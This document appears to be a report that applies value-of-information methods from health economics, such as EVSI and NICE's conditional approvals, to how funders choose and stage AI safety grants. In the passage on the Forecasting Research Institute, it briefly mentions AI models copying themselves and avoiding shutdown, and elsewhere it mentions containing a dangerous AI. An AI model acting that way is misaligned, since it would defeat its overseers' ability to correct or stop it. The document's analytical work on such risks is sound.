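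The EVPPI is harder to calculate because it contains an average inside another average. The obvious method is to fix the input of interest at one value, run thousands of simulations of everything else, and repeat for many values. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, explained a shortcut that uses only the original simulations. Analysts plot each treatment's net benefit against the input and fit a flexible curve through the points. The height of the curve is the treatment's expected net benefit for that value of the input. Analysts then take the height of the highest curve at each simulated value and average these heights.

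To estimate the EVSI, analysts also simulate a study for each draw. If a draw contains a 30 percent cure rate, for instance, they simulate how many of 100 patients would recover at that rate. They then fit the curve against the simulated results instead of the true rate, since a real decision maker would see only the results.

*Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently* (Kunst, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) reports that an EVSI calculation could take weeks or months before faster methods existed, and compares four of them. The curve-fitting method is relatively simple but works poorly when a study measures more than five or six outcomes. Moment matching works with any number of outcomes, but analysts have to rerun the whole simulation 30 to 50 times.

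Most of these calculations assume an ideal randomised trial. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information accounting for missing data* (2026) extends them to studies that lose some of their data. In *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information for Observational Studies*, Benetti, Baio and Heath (2026) simulated a randomised trial, removed some participants so that the two groups no longer matched, and applied the usual statistical correction. Even after the correction, the study was worth less than the randomised trial, and the loss grew as the groups became less alike.

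That result matters for AI safety because researchers will often have to compare developers who chose a safety method with those who didn't. A funder who valued such a comparison as if it were a randomised trial would pay too much for it.

### A medical case: repairing complex aneurysms

Ciani, Epstein and colleagues (2018), in *Decision uncertainty and value of further research*, used these methods to work out what research was needed on a new operation for aortic aneurysms, which are bulges in the body's main artery that can burst. Surgeons can repair an aneurysm through open surgery or by placing a fabric-covered tube, called a stent-graft, inside the artery. About 15 percent of aneurysms in the abdomen are complex, for example because they involve the arteries to the kidneys. For these, surgeons can use a fenestrated stent-graft, which has small openings that let blood through to the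 kidneys. The device's list price was £16,500.

No randomised trial had compared the device with open surgery. Ciani and colleagues found seven observational comparisons, four of which adjusted for differences between the patients. The results of those four varied widely for deaths around the time of the operation. In one, the odds of dying were five times as high with the device as with open surgery, and in another they were a fifth as high. The combined estimate put the odds with the device at 0.54 times those with open surgery, but in a new study the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 6.24.

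They then modelled patients' remaining lives. On average the device added 0.209 QALYs and £15,606 in costs per patient, or about £74,580 per QALY. On this evidence, a health service with a threshold of £20,000 per QALY should reject the device, though there is a 9 percent chance that the device is cost-effective and rejecting it is wrong.

Ciani and colleagues estimated the EVPI by running 1,000 simulations. They assumed that 1,782 British patients a year would be eligible, and they counted ten years of patients because newer products might replace the device after that. The EVPI was £11.2 million, or about £630 per patient. The death rate around the time of the operation with the device, and how it compared with the rate for open surgery, accounted for 92 percent of the EVPI. The cost of the procedure accounted for the rest.

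On these results, a large, long trial would cost more than its answer was worth. But deaths around the time of an operation happen quickly, so a randomised trial with a short follow-up, or possibly a good observational study, might settle the question. Ciani and colleagues did not calculate the EVSI of a specific trial, so their results suggest which kinds of study might be worthwhile but do not show that any would be. A discount might help as much as research. At a price of £7,500, the device would cost about £34,400 per QALY.

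The £11.2 million leaves out one important uncertainty. There was little evidence on what happened to patients years after receiving the new device, so the model used figures from a trial of ordinary stent-grafts. The simulations allow for statistical error in those figures, but not for the possibility that they don't apply to the new device. A funder who tests a safety method on today's AI models and assumes it will work on later ones faces the same problem.

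The EVPI also depends on how many people the decision affects. The review *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies* (2026) describes an Irish analysis of a leukaemia treatment for which only six children a year were eligible. Its EVPI was €314,455, which would not pay for much of a trial. Ciani and colleagues noted that their own figure would rise if it included patients in other countries, who would benefit from the same research.

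Funders of AI safety can share results in the same way. Suppose a smaller funder has $10 million, and each programme would avert a tenth as much harm for a tenth of the money. The good pilot would be worth only 4.5 units to that funder, less than its $5 million cost. Ten such funders could each pay $500,000 and all gain, as long as they all used the result.

### Which uncertainties in AI safety are worth resolving

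The table lists five questions that could change the funder's choice in the worked example, with the value of knowing each answer for certain. The last two values need extra invented assumptions. One is that the safeguards are equally likely to avert 50 or 150 units, which keeps their average at 100. The other is that if the funder doesn't pay for the safeguards, there is an even chance that a second foundation will, and that it will drop a grant worth 60 units to do so.

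| Question | Value of a certain answer | A study that could help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the research answer its question? | 30 units | Fund the hardest part of the work for a few months | Early progress may not last |
| Will the answer hold for stronger systems? | 40 units | Test the method on the next generation of models | Those models may still be too unlike superhuman ones |
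| Will developers adopt it? | 40 units | Try it in one developer's training process | Developers can change their minds |
| How much harm do the safeguards avert? | 15 units | Run a larger randomised trial with current models | Laboratory tasks are not attacks |
| Will another foundation pay for the safeguards? | 10 units | Ask the foundation | Its plans may change |

The last question may be the best place to start, although it has the lowest value. Its ten units are worth $10 million to this funder, and asking it costs almost nothing.

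Whether a method will still work on stronger systems is much harder to study. Researchers could develop a method on current models, record how well they expect it to work on the next generation, and test it when those models arrive. They could also test safety methods from 2023 on models from 2026. Either test is useful only if it exposes many of the methods that would eventually fail.

Suppose 95 percent of the methods that would work on superhuman systems pass the test. The test can then change the funder's decision only if it rejects at least 37 percent of the methods that would not work. If it rejects only 20 percent, a pass raises the chance that the method would work on superhuman systems from 40 to 44 percent. The research's overall chance of success rises from 8 to 8.8 percent, which is too little to change the decision. Researchers can make the test harder to pass by developing the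 method on a much weaker model and trying it on the strongest one available, and by paying other people to break the method.

Even an accurate test of this step is worth less than the $5 million pilot, because the pilot gives evidence on all three steps together. If a test were right about as often as the pilot, with positive results in 75 percent of cases where the answer would hold and 10 percent of cases where it wouldn't, its EVSI would be 24 units, compared with 44.8 for the pilot. After a positive result, the research could still fail to answer its question, or developers could ignore the answer.

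In the example, finding out whether developers would adopt the method is just as valuable and should be cheaper. A funder can ask developers what evidence they would need and how much extra computing they would accept, then pay for a trial on a current model. A refusal to adopt the method would be a strong warning, though a promise to adopt it might not mean much.

Research on the safeguards' effects could also change the decision. A larger version of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, using current models, would show more clearly how much harm a filter could prevent.

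Another uncertainty is how much extra computing power helps safety research. Gan finds that it adds relatively little when much of the progress would happen anyway. A funder about to rent chips for several research groups could first provide them to some groups chosen by lottery, then compare what those groups produce with what the others produce.

Some large uncertainties are not worth studying for this purpose. The AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 disagreed widely about the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of power. Knowing the true figure could easily change how a funder divides its money, so its EVPPI may be high. But no study could reveal that figure soon, so the EVSI of any actual study is probably close to zero.

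A well-run study can still measure the wrong thing. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* describes a shadow run, in which a company tests an AI system without using its output. The company can count the system's errors but can't see how much money the system would make, so the run's EVSI for that question is zero. Likewise, a mathematical result on a simplified problem may show that a research team is talented without showing whether developers could use the team's theory.

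### Attempts to put numbers on these questions

Value of information analysis is not routine even in medicine. In *A Step Closer to Better Research Prioritization* (2020), the editorial that accompanied the ISPOR reports, Fleurence and Selby wrote that research funders do not regularly use quantitative methods to set priorities. The review of advanced cell therapies found only three published analyses. In AI safety, a few projects use the term "value of information", but no published study seems to calculate how much a piece of research would improve the division of a budget.

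The most careful of these comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which brought together people who were sceptical of AI risk and people who were worried about it, and looked for questions whose answers would change their forecasts. One of the strongest questions that will be settled by 2030 was whether METR, an independent group that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that models had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics mostly found theoretical arguments unconvincing but would change their views after real-world demonstrations.

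However, this project measured changes in forecasts, not in decisions. FRI illustrates its measure with an imaginary forecaster, Eve, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3 percent. Eve would keep that estimate whether or not a cyberattack killed or injured at least 100 people before 2030, so the measure gives the question no value for her. A funder needs to test whether information would change its decision. The weak pilot in the worked example is worthless because it changes the funder's forecast but not its decision. News that a developer will adopt a safety method might hardly change anyone's estimate of catastrophe, yet it could change which grant the funder makes.

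For *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates surveyed 42 people about the steps that could lead to an AI catastrophe and combined randomly chosen answers in 5,000 simulations. Bates concluded that the best single question for distinguishing low-risk worlds from high-risk ones is whether people could contain a dangerous AI. The analysis treats disagreement between respondents as a measure of how uncertain the world is, which it may not be. It also estimates the size of the risk without comparing grants, so a funder would still have to work out whether an answer about containment favoured safeguards or research.

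The web page *Expected Value of AI Safety Research* estimates that learning how difficult alignment is would be worth $1 billion to $10 billion, and that learning the overall level of risk would be worth $10 billion to $100 billion. It shows no calculation for either estimate, and it gives current annual spending on safety research as about $100 million in one place and $500 million to $700 million in another.

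The page's own formula also contradicts these figures. It multiplies the chance of a catastrophe, the share of the risk that research removes, and the value of the harm prevented, then subtracts a research cost of about $1 billion a year. At the lowest values in the page's ranges, the benefit is 0.01 × 0.05 × $10¹⁵, or $500 billion, so research is worth funding under every assumption in those ranges. Learning which assumption is right could not change that decision, so under this formula that knowledge is worth nothing.

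O'Brien and colleagues surveyed specialists for a more practical purpose, to guide funders towards research areas, but did not ask which findings would change the specialists' ratings. A follow-up survey could include that question, starting with areas such as verifiable AI designs, where respondents disagreed strongly and a good study might show who was right.

### How far to trust the answer

The value of a study depends heavily on what the funder believes beforehand. The next table repeats the worked example, changing only the research programme's initial chance of success.

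| Initial chance of success | Best choice without more information | EVPI | EVSI of the $5 million pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Safeguards | 9 units | 0 units |
| 8% | Safeguards | 72 units | 44.8 units |
| 10% | Either | 90 units | 58.5 units |
| 20% | Research | 80 units | 27 units |
| 30% | Research | 70 units | 0 units |

Information is worth most when the two options seem equally good, because even weak evidence can then change the funder's choice. At 1 percent, the funder would not choose the research even after a positive pilot result, and at 30 percent, the funder would not give it up even after a negative one. People who strongly disagree about the research could therefore agree that the pilot is a waste of money.

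When evidence doesn't settle the probabilities, *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) recommends calculating the value of information for every set of probabilities that fits the evidence. An analyst who checks only the most optimistic and most pessimistic assumptions can miss the highest value. In the table, those extremes give an EVPI of 9 and 70 units, but the highest EVPI is 90. If the pilot could be worth anything from 0 to 58.5 units, the calculation hasn't settled whether the funder should pay for it.

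The value of studying a programme also depends on how much its benefit could vary around the average. The research in the worked example averts either 1,000 units or none. If it were certain to avert between 70 and 90 units, its average could still be 80, but the EVPI would be zero because the safeguards would be better in every case. Funders therefore need to know whether a programme is likely to achieve either a great deal or nothing, or something modest in any case.

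A funder may also ignore the result, for example because staff have made promises to grantees or board members distrust a pilot that the research team ran itself. If there is only an even chance that a positive result would lead the funder to switch to the research, the pilot's value falls by half, to 22.4 units. Before paying for a pilot, a funder could write down which result would lead it to switch and choose independent people to judge the result.

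Trusting a pilot too much also does harm. Suppose the funder mistakes the weak pilot for the good one and switches to the research after any positive result. The funder would then avert 97.2 units on average, compared with 100 without a pilot, and would also have spent the $5 million.

This mistake would be easy to make, because nobody can measure how accurate a pilot is for systems that don't exist. In medicine, statisticians can work out from a trial's size how often it will give a misleading result by chance, but a real funder would have to guess the 75 and 10 percent used in the worked example. If superhuman systems work very differently from today's, the pilot's result may be unrelated to whether the research will succeed.

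The funder can include that possibility in the calculation by assuming that the pilot is either as accurate as described or completely uninformative, meaning that positive results are equally common whether the research would succeed or fail. If these two cases are equally likely, the EVSI is still about 21 units. The pilot covers its cost if it has more than about a 17 percent chance of being informative. Someone who shares Geoffrey Irving's expectation of a "phase shift" beyond human ability might put that chance lower, while someone who expects the gradual progress that Shah and colleagues assume would probably put it much higher.

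## Funding in stages while evidence is gathered

A funder who pays for a pilot must also decide what to do about the main programme while the pilot runs. Health services face the same choice when a company offers them a promising drug before its trials have finished.

### Four possible decisions

Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016), in *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies*, describe four decisions a health service can make about a new treatment:

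- approve it for general use
- approve it with research, so that patients can have it while a study continues
- allow it only in research, so that only patients in a suitable study can have it
- reject it

A health service can't always approve a treatment first and study it later. Once doctors can prescribe the treatment, many will consider it unethical to run a trial in which some patients go without it. The manufacturer also has little reason to pay for a study that might produce unfavorable results.

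### The questions behind each decision

The algorithm starts with the treatment's expected net benefit. If this is negative, the health service can rule out unconditional approval. Even if it is positive, the health service might do better to wait for evidence before approving the treatment.

The committee then asks whether more research is likely to be worth its cost and, if so, whether approving the treatment would help or prevent that research. The table shows which decision follows from the answers when a treatment has no large irrecoverable costs, meaning money or effort that the health service cannot get back if it later reverses its decision.

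| Expected net benefit | Is more research worthwhile? | When is the research possible? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | No | | Approve |
| Positive | Yes | Even after approval | Approve with research |
| Positive | Yes | Only before approval | Only in research if the evidence is worth more than early access, otherwise approve |
| Negative | No | | Reject |
| Negative | Yes | Even without approval | Only in research |
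| Negative | Yes | Only after approval | Approve with research if the evidence is worth more than the health lost, otherwise reject |

Suppose a hypothetical drug has a net benefit of 0.1 QALYs per patient and 1,000 patients a year could take it. A three-year trial is possible only if the health service withholds approval, so patients would lose 300 QALYs in total during the trial. If the trial's results would be worth 500 QALYs to later patients, after subtracting the cost of the trial, the health service should allow the drug only in research. If they would be worth only 200 QALYs, it should approve the drug now.

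In the last row of the table, a health service can approve a treatment that it expects to do more harm than good overall, because some evidence appears only when many people use a treatment. For example, wide use can reveal rare side effects or show how much surgeons improve with practice.

The committee also asks whether any of the uncertainty will go away without a study. *Uncertainty, Evidence and Irrecoverable Costs* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of the heart drug clopidogrel, whose price was likely to fall when its patent expired. If a drug is about to become so cheap that it will be good value whatever a trial finds, the trial may not be worth paying for.

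Irrecoverable costs make waiting more attractive, but only if the decision might change later. If it might, a health service may be right to restrict a treatment to research, even if the treatment looks cost-effective and researchers could still study it after approval. The service may even be right to reject the treatment for now if a price change or a competing product could soon alter the decision.

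### A treatment for angina

Claxton and colleagues applied these questions to enhanced external counterpulsation (EECP), a treatment for angina, the chest pain caused by too little blood reaching the heart. During EECP, inflatable cuffs squeeze the patient's legs in time with the heartbeat.

At a threshold of £20,000 per QALY, EECP was only just cost-effective. A randomised trial suggested that patients had a better quality of life after 12 months, but nobody had measured how long the improvement lasted, so the analysts had to ask clinical experts how likely patients were to keep benefiting in later years. Because the margin was so narrow, a longer study could easily change the decision, so more research looked potentially worthwhile.

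EECP also has two kinds of irrecoverable cost. The first is the price of the machine. Suppose a machine costs £100,000 and lasts ten years (the figures in this paragraph and the next are invented). Analysts normally divide that cost among all the patients the machine will treat. If a study leads the NHS to abandon EECP after two years, the £80,000 they assigned to later patients is lost.

The other is the cost of each course of treatment, which the NHS pays at the start while the benefit builds up over years. If a course costs £4,000, the money would have produced 0.2 QALYs elsewhere, and a patient who gains 0.05 QALYs a year takes four years to make up for that. Angina is a long-term condition, so a patient can wait for the study's results and still have the treatment. Someone with an acute illness can't, and for them waiting would save nothing.

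These answers favour allowing EECP only in research, unless patients would lose more by waiting than the NHS would risk by buying machines early. If EECP had no irrecoverable costs and researchers could study it after approval, the same evidence would favour approval with research. NICE never appraised EECP, so this was a hypothetical exercise.

### How often the promised evidence arrived

NICE has made conditional decisions since its early years. *When does NICE recommend the use of health technologies* (Longworth, Youn and colleagues, 2013) found 29 pieces of final guidance containing them up to January 2010. Of these, 86 percent allowed a treatment only in research, mostly because NICE did not consider it cost-effective. NICE was making conditional decisions less often over time.

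Pijeira Perez and Hughes (2025), in *Pharmaceutical Technologies Conditionally Approved*, checked what happened after 54 conditional decisions about medicines.

| NICE's decision | Medicines | Came back with new evidence | Fully met NICE's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in research | 13 | 9 | 2 |
| Approve with research | 41 | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 54 | 16 | 6 |

Companies supplied new evidence for 69 percent of the medicines that NICE had restricted to research, compared with 17 percent of those it had already approved. This is consistent with companies losing interest in research after approval, although some of the approved medicines may not have been due for another review. The evidence was often weak too. According to the longer version of the study, *Evidence following conditional NICE technology appraisal recommendations*, only eight of the 26 randomised trials had a low risk of bias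 in every respect.

The Cancer Drugs Fund is stricter about timing. Since its reform in 2016, it has funded promising cancer drugs for a limited period, after which NICE decides again whether to recommend them. It has £340 million a year, and in 2022 the government created a fund of the same size for other medicines.

Even with a fixed review, many questions stay open. Okediji, Austin and colleagues examined 12 randomly chosen cases in *Does Participation in the UK Cancer Drugs Fund Resolve Uncertainty*, a preliminary analysis presented in November 2026. They counted 30 uncertainties that NICE had wanted to settle. By the time of the new decision, 37 percent were resolved, 17 percent partly resolved and 47 percent unresolved.

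### How often funding stopped

NICE rarely refuses a drug that has been in the Cancer Drugs Fund. In *Bridging the Uncertainty*, Afsardeir and Ruiz de Villa counted 24 new decisions between February 2022 and March 2025. NICE recommended 23 of the drugs, five of them for a narrower group of patients, and refused one. The median time from entering the fund to routine funding was 43.6 months. In an earlier study, *An evaluation of managed access agreements in England based on stakeholder experience*, Farmer, Barnish and colleagues (2023) found that NICE had recommended 23 of 25 drugs. The two counts may include some of the same drugs. NICE did turn down Keytruda for one group of bladder cancer patients after its time in the fund, as reported in International Pharma's *Merck’s Keytruda pulled from England’s Cancer Drugs Fund in bladder cancer*.

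One explanation is that NICE chose good drugs. Afsardeir and Ruiz de Villa found that the health gains companies claimed at the end were close to those they had claimed at the start. But these were the companies' own estimates, and results in ordinary use could be worse. *Improving the use of real-world evidence from managed access* (Claire, Adam and colleagues, 2025) reports that NHS patients typically died sooner than patients in the trials. The NHS routinely collected this data, but analysts rarely used it to update their cost-effectiveness estimates. Claire and colleagues judged that the data would probably have influenced NICE's committee in 5 of 11 cases. NICE's analysts had mostly picked cases where the NHS results seemed to differ from the trials, so the share among all drugs is probably lower.

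The other explanation is that refusing a drug is difficult by then. Farmer and colleagues held focus groups with 57 people involved in these agreements, including officials, doctors, patients and company representatives. Committee chairs said the prospect of taking a drug away did not bias them, but they knew a refusal could affect patients already on the drug and force hospitals to reorganise services built around it. Some participants thought companies could become less flexible on price for the same reason. Others said NICE had sometimes used an agreement to delay or avoid a refusal when more evidence was unlikely to help.

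NICE's refusal rate of 1 in 24 is a reason for funders to be cautious about relying on stopping weak programmes later. The evidence may still have been useful by leading to narrower approvals or lower prices, though the prices are confidential.

### Turning the decisions into grants

Each of the four decisions has an equivalent in grantmaking.

| Decision in HTA | Grant | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
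| Approve | Full support | The programme looks worthwhile and no affordable study is likely to change that |
| Approve with research | Support with a required evaluation | The programme looks worthwhile and an evaluation can run alongside it, or only the full programme can produce the evidence |
| Only in research | A pilot only | A small study could change the decision, and full funding would prevent the study or commit too much money |
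| Reject | Refusal | The programme doesn't look worthwhile and no affordable study is likely to change that |

Funding on the condition of an evaluation often suits near-term safeguards. Suppose a funder pays to introduce two-step login at 200 small hospitals and can reach only 50 a year. If it chooses the order by lottery, it can compare break-ins at the hospitals that have the new login with break-ins at those still waiting. Starting at all 200 at once would remove that comparison, so the evaluation has to be planned from the beginning, just as some drug trials have to start before approval.

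In the worked example, the research programme has a negative net benefit, so the funder can rule out full support. The $5 million pilot from the previous section is worth much more than it costs, and researchers can run it without the full grant. The funder should therefore pay only for the pilot. If the weak pilot were the only study available, the funder should refuse funding.

A funder can also pay for the main programme in stages. Suppose it gives the research $40 million, holds back the other $60 million, and then reviews progress as accurately as the $5 million pilot would. If the review is negative, the funder spends what is left on safeguards, at one unit per $1 million. The payment schedule is invented, like the rest of the example.

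| What the funder does | Expected harm averted |
|---|---|
| Pays for the safeguards | 100 units |
| Pays for the whole research programme at once | 80 units |
| Pays in stages and keeps $60 million if it stops | 111 units |
| Pays in stages but keeps only $30 million if it stops | 85 units |

Of the 111 units in the third row, 60 come from the 6 percent of cases where the research succeeds after a positive review, and about 51 come from spending the remaining $60 million on safeguards in the 84.8 percent of cases where the review is negative. The research is therefore a better use of the money than the safeguards when it is funded in stages, but a worse one when it is funded all at once.

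That advantage depends on how much money the funder can keep when it stops. Staff contracts, office leases and chips bought in advance reduce the amount. In this example, the funder has to keep at least $47 million for the staged research to match the safeguards. It can keep more by renting chips and signing short leases. Some losses are not financial. Researchers who left other projects may be unable to restart them, and nobody can withdraw a published result that turns out to speed up dangerous work.

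### The terms of Resolution's grant

According to Resolution, $108 million of its $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving is a base amount, which includes a small budget for grants to other researchers. The other $52 million, about a third of the total, depends on hiring success and computing needs.

Both conditions concern Resolution's growth. They protect Coefficient Giving from paying for staff and computing power that Resolution can't use. Uncertainty about that growth will go away by itself, since the number of people Resolution has hired will be known within a couple of years. The conditions don't test whether the research will answer its questions, hold for later systems or reach developers. Under the published terms, no money depends on a proof, an experiment or a developer's use of the work, so Resolution could receive the full amount without producing a useful research result.

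There is a reasonable argument for these terms. Resolution wants a critical mass of researchers working closely together on several related topics, and a small pilot can't show whether such a group achieves more than its members would separately. If only the full programme can produce that evidence, approval with research may be the right choice under the 2016 algorithm, even for a programme that looks slightly worse than the alternatives. But producing the evidence would require an evaluation, and the published terms do not mention one. Other funders may end up judging the results, because Resolution hopes to raise money more widely once it has shown success with partly automated research.

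Some of Coefficient Giving's other grants work more like stages. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved the money 12 days after the first conversation. It also recommended $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI, more than double its support over the previous four years. A funder can review an established group's past work before deciding on a larger grant. Resolution was new, so Coefficient Giving had only its researchers' earlier records to assess.

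### Programmes that are hard to stop

A staged grant is useful only if the funder is willing to stop. In the staged example, the funder should choose the safeguards from the start if there is less than about a 65 percent chance that it would stop after a negative review. Stopping may be hard because, by the time of the review, researchers may have moved house or turned down other jobs, and the grantmaker who recommended the programme may not want to admit a mistake.

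Stopping funding is especially awkward when the promised evidence never arrives. Claxton and colleagues point out that if a drug company doesn't do its study, NICE has to decide again on the same evidence as before. Patients could fairly ask why it is now refusing a drug that it approved on that evidence. In a later report, *Informing a decision framework for when NICE should recommend*, Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012) concluded that NICE had no credible way to punish companies for failing to do the research.

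A funder has more freedom, because it can set an end date, require a new application, and say at the start that it will not renew the grant without the agreed evaluation. The Cancer Drugs Fund has a useful rule for people who depend on a programme. If NICE refuses a drug, the company must keep paying for patients already taking it. A funder could similarly reserve money for several months of salaries after a grant ends. If it reserved $10 million in the staged example, the expected result would fall from 111 to about 102 units, still slightly better than the safeguards.

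### Milestones that are easy to meet

If the next payment depends on a milestone, researchers have a reason to choose work that will meet it. A theory group could promise a certain number of papers, or prove theorems under assumptions so simple that the results have little bearing on real AI systems. Farmer and colleagues heard a related concern about medicines, that patients whose treatment might end could feel pressure to report good results and play down bad ones.

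This is a good reason to avoid counting papers, but a funder can still ask for evidence. It can choose a test that bears on its next decision, such as whether a theory correctly predicts how a larger model will behave. It can pay people outside the team to run the test, and pay the team for completing it whatever the result. The team will still hope for a good result if more money depends on it, so using outside testers matters more than the payment rule.

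For some theoretical work, no informative test may be possible within two or three years. A milestone would then add paperwork and push researchers towards easier problems. There is no reason to pay in stages if reviewers can't tell success from failure, so the funder should decide at the start whether the programme is worth its full cost.

### Researchers who need secure jobs

Good researchers may not leave a university or an AI company for a job that could end after a review. A pilot might then fail because it was too short to attract the right people, and the funder would wrongly conclude that the idea was bad. Coefficient Giving points out that organisations need time to hire and plan. Resolution says it pays much more than nonprofits and universities usually do, but will not match the equity that leading AI developers offer.

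A funder can reduce this problem by guaranteeing salaries for several years and making only expansion conditional. Resolution's grant has roughly this structure, with two thirds of the money in the base amount. But the funder can't recover the guaranteed money after a bad review. In the staged example, the funder could guarantee up to about $53 million before the research became a worse choice than the safeguards. A more accurate review would allow a larger guarantee.

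Clear rules also make conditional funding less discouraging. Claxton and colleagues argue that if companies know in advance when NICE will restrict a drug to use in research, they can do the necessary study earlier, lower the price, or accept the restriction. A funder could likewise publish what evidence it expects to see before it will turn a pilot into a large grant. Researchers could then design the pilot to provide that evidence, or look for another funder before they leave their current jobs.

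## How the time left changes the balance

Pilots and reviews give a funder better evidence but take time, and research on future systems has to finish before those systems arrive. A proof that would have made superhuman AI safe prevents no harm if it comes after a dangerous system is out of control. Delay also makes safeguards less valuable, because a filter built for one model may be useless once the company replaces that model. If a model stays in use for 12 months and its filter takes 6 months to fund and build, half the possible benefit is lost before the filter starts working.

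### Discount rates and deadlines

Health economists use a discount rate, which lowers the value of costs and benefits by a fixed percentage for each year until they occur. NICE normally uses 3.5 percent. At that rate, a QALY gained in ten years counts as 0.71 QALYs, and one gained in eleven years counts as 0.68.

When research has a deadline, a year's delay matters only if it makes the research finish too late, in which case all its value is lost. The expected loss therefore depends on the chance that the deadline falls within that year. A constant discount rate would describe this loss well if the chance were the same every year, but AI forecasters think the deadline is much more likely to fall in some years than others, and they disagree about which.

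### What waiting costs in the worked example

The $5 million pilot had a net gain of 39.8 units, assuming that the funder lost nothing by waiting for the result. Suppose instead that waiting adds a chance q that the research comes too late, while the safeguards still lose nothing. As before, the numbers are invented. The pilot's net gain becomes:

**60(1 − q) + 84.8 − 5 − 100 = 39.8 − 60q**

Delay reduces only the 60 units that come from cases where the pilot is positive and the research succeeds. The other terms are the same as in the original calculation.

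The net gain is 24.8 units if q is 25 percent, 9.8 units if q is 50 percent, and zero if q is about 66 percent. If the safeguards also lost a tenth of their benefit during the wait, the net gain would reach zero when q is about 52 percent.

The pilot is worthwhile even at such a high risk of lateness because this funder would not have paid for the research without it. A funder who gives the research a 20 percent chance of success would pay for it immediately, and so has much more to lose by waiting. For that funder, the same pilot is worthwhile only if q is below about 15 percent.

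### The case for preparing for an early arrival

Money can also go to work that helps only if advanced AI arrives early. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that such work may deserve more money than the probability of early arrival suggests. The paper compares two cases, in which roughly human-level AI arrives either within 20 years or 20 to 70 years after 2015.

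One reason is diminishing returns. If AI arrives late, many more people will have worked on safety by then, so an extra grant today will make up a smaller share of the total work. Because nobody knows how hard the problem is, Cotton-Barratt assumes that each doubling of the total work raises the chance of success by about the same amount. Suppose people will spend $1 billion on safety before an early arrival and $10 billion before a late one (invented figures). An extra $100 million adds 10 percent to the first total and 1 percent to the second, so it raises the chance of success almost ten times as much if AI arrives early.

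The other reason, which Cotton-Barratt calls nearsightedness, is that researchers can make better guesses about systems that will arrive soon. In *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, a Future of Life Institute interview article, Cotton-Barratt warned that work on distant scenarios "might turn out to be completely confused" because researchers had imagined the wrong kind of AI.

The first of the paper's two models multiplies three ratios:

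**value of early-case work ÷ value of late-case work = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × (total late-case work ÷ total early-case work)**

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues for estimates, and the median answers were that an early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as a late one, that today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the late case would receive 10 times as much work. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so a little extra work on the early case would be about three times as valuable as the same work on the late case.

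The second model assumes that work done now attracts more people later, which helps most if there is a lot of time. In that model, work on the late case is about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early case. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models and tentatively concludes that the early case deserved more attention than it was getting.

The estimates are too rough to support a precise split. In the first model, combining the lowest answer to each question gives a ratio of 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. The assumption about diminishing returns also fails when there is too little time to use the money. A new theory institute that spends its first year hiring adds nothing if the critical systems arrive that year. The Future of Life Institute's article suggests concentrating on essentials, such as making AI systems more transparent, if five years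 remain, and allowing more theory if thirty years remain.

### Forecasts that are decades apart

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts for advanced AI much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development by much.

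Their main evidence is a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI caused roughly 80 percent of the speed-up. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

Other specialists expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts, made in April and May, about AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. The overall chance by 2039 is therefore roughly 20 percent,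 or about 1.5 percent a year if spread evenly.

The table applies these forecasts to two choices. One is the $5 million pilot, assuming it delays some quick research from early 2027 to early 2028. The other is a new hypothetical programme that costs $100 million and has a 40 percent chance of averting 1,000 units of harm, but only if the advanced AI arrives before 2028.

| Forecast | Chance of arrival before 2028 | Net gain from the pilot | Harm averted by the early-arrival programme |
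|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, upper end | 65% | 0.8 units | 260 units |
| Lifland and colleagues, lower end | 35% | 18.8 units | 140 units |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | about 1.5% | about 39 units | about 6 units |

The safeguards avert 100 units, so the early-arrival programme is better if the chance of arrival before 2028 is above 25 percent. A funder who accepts the shorter forecast should favour that programme and be wary of slow pilots, while one who accepts the longer forecast has time for the pilot and should not fund the early-arrival programme.

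Long theory projects lose the most expected benefit under the shorter forecast. If the research in the worked example takes three years and the estimate of 80 units averted assumes that it finishes in time, the chance of arrival before 2028 is enough to cut its expected benefit to between 28 and 52 units. The chance of arrival in 2028 or 2029 would cut it further. Under the slower forecast, the research would still avert about 76 units.

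Both forecasts are open to doubt. The panel answered before METR's report came out, and such panels have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Still, underestimating 18 months of progress doesn't show that a date of 2050 is decades too late.

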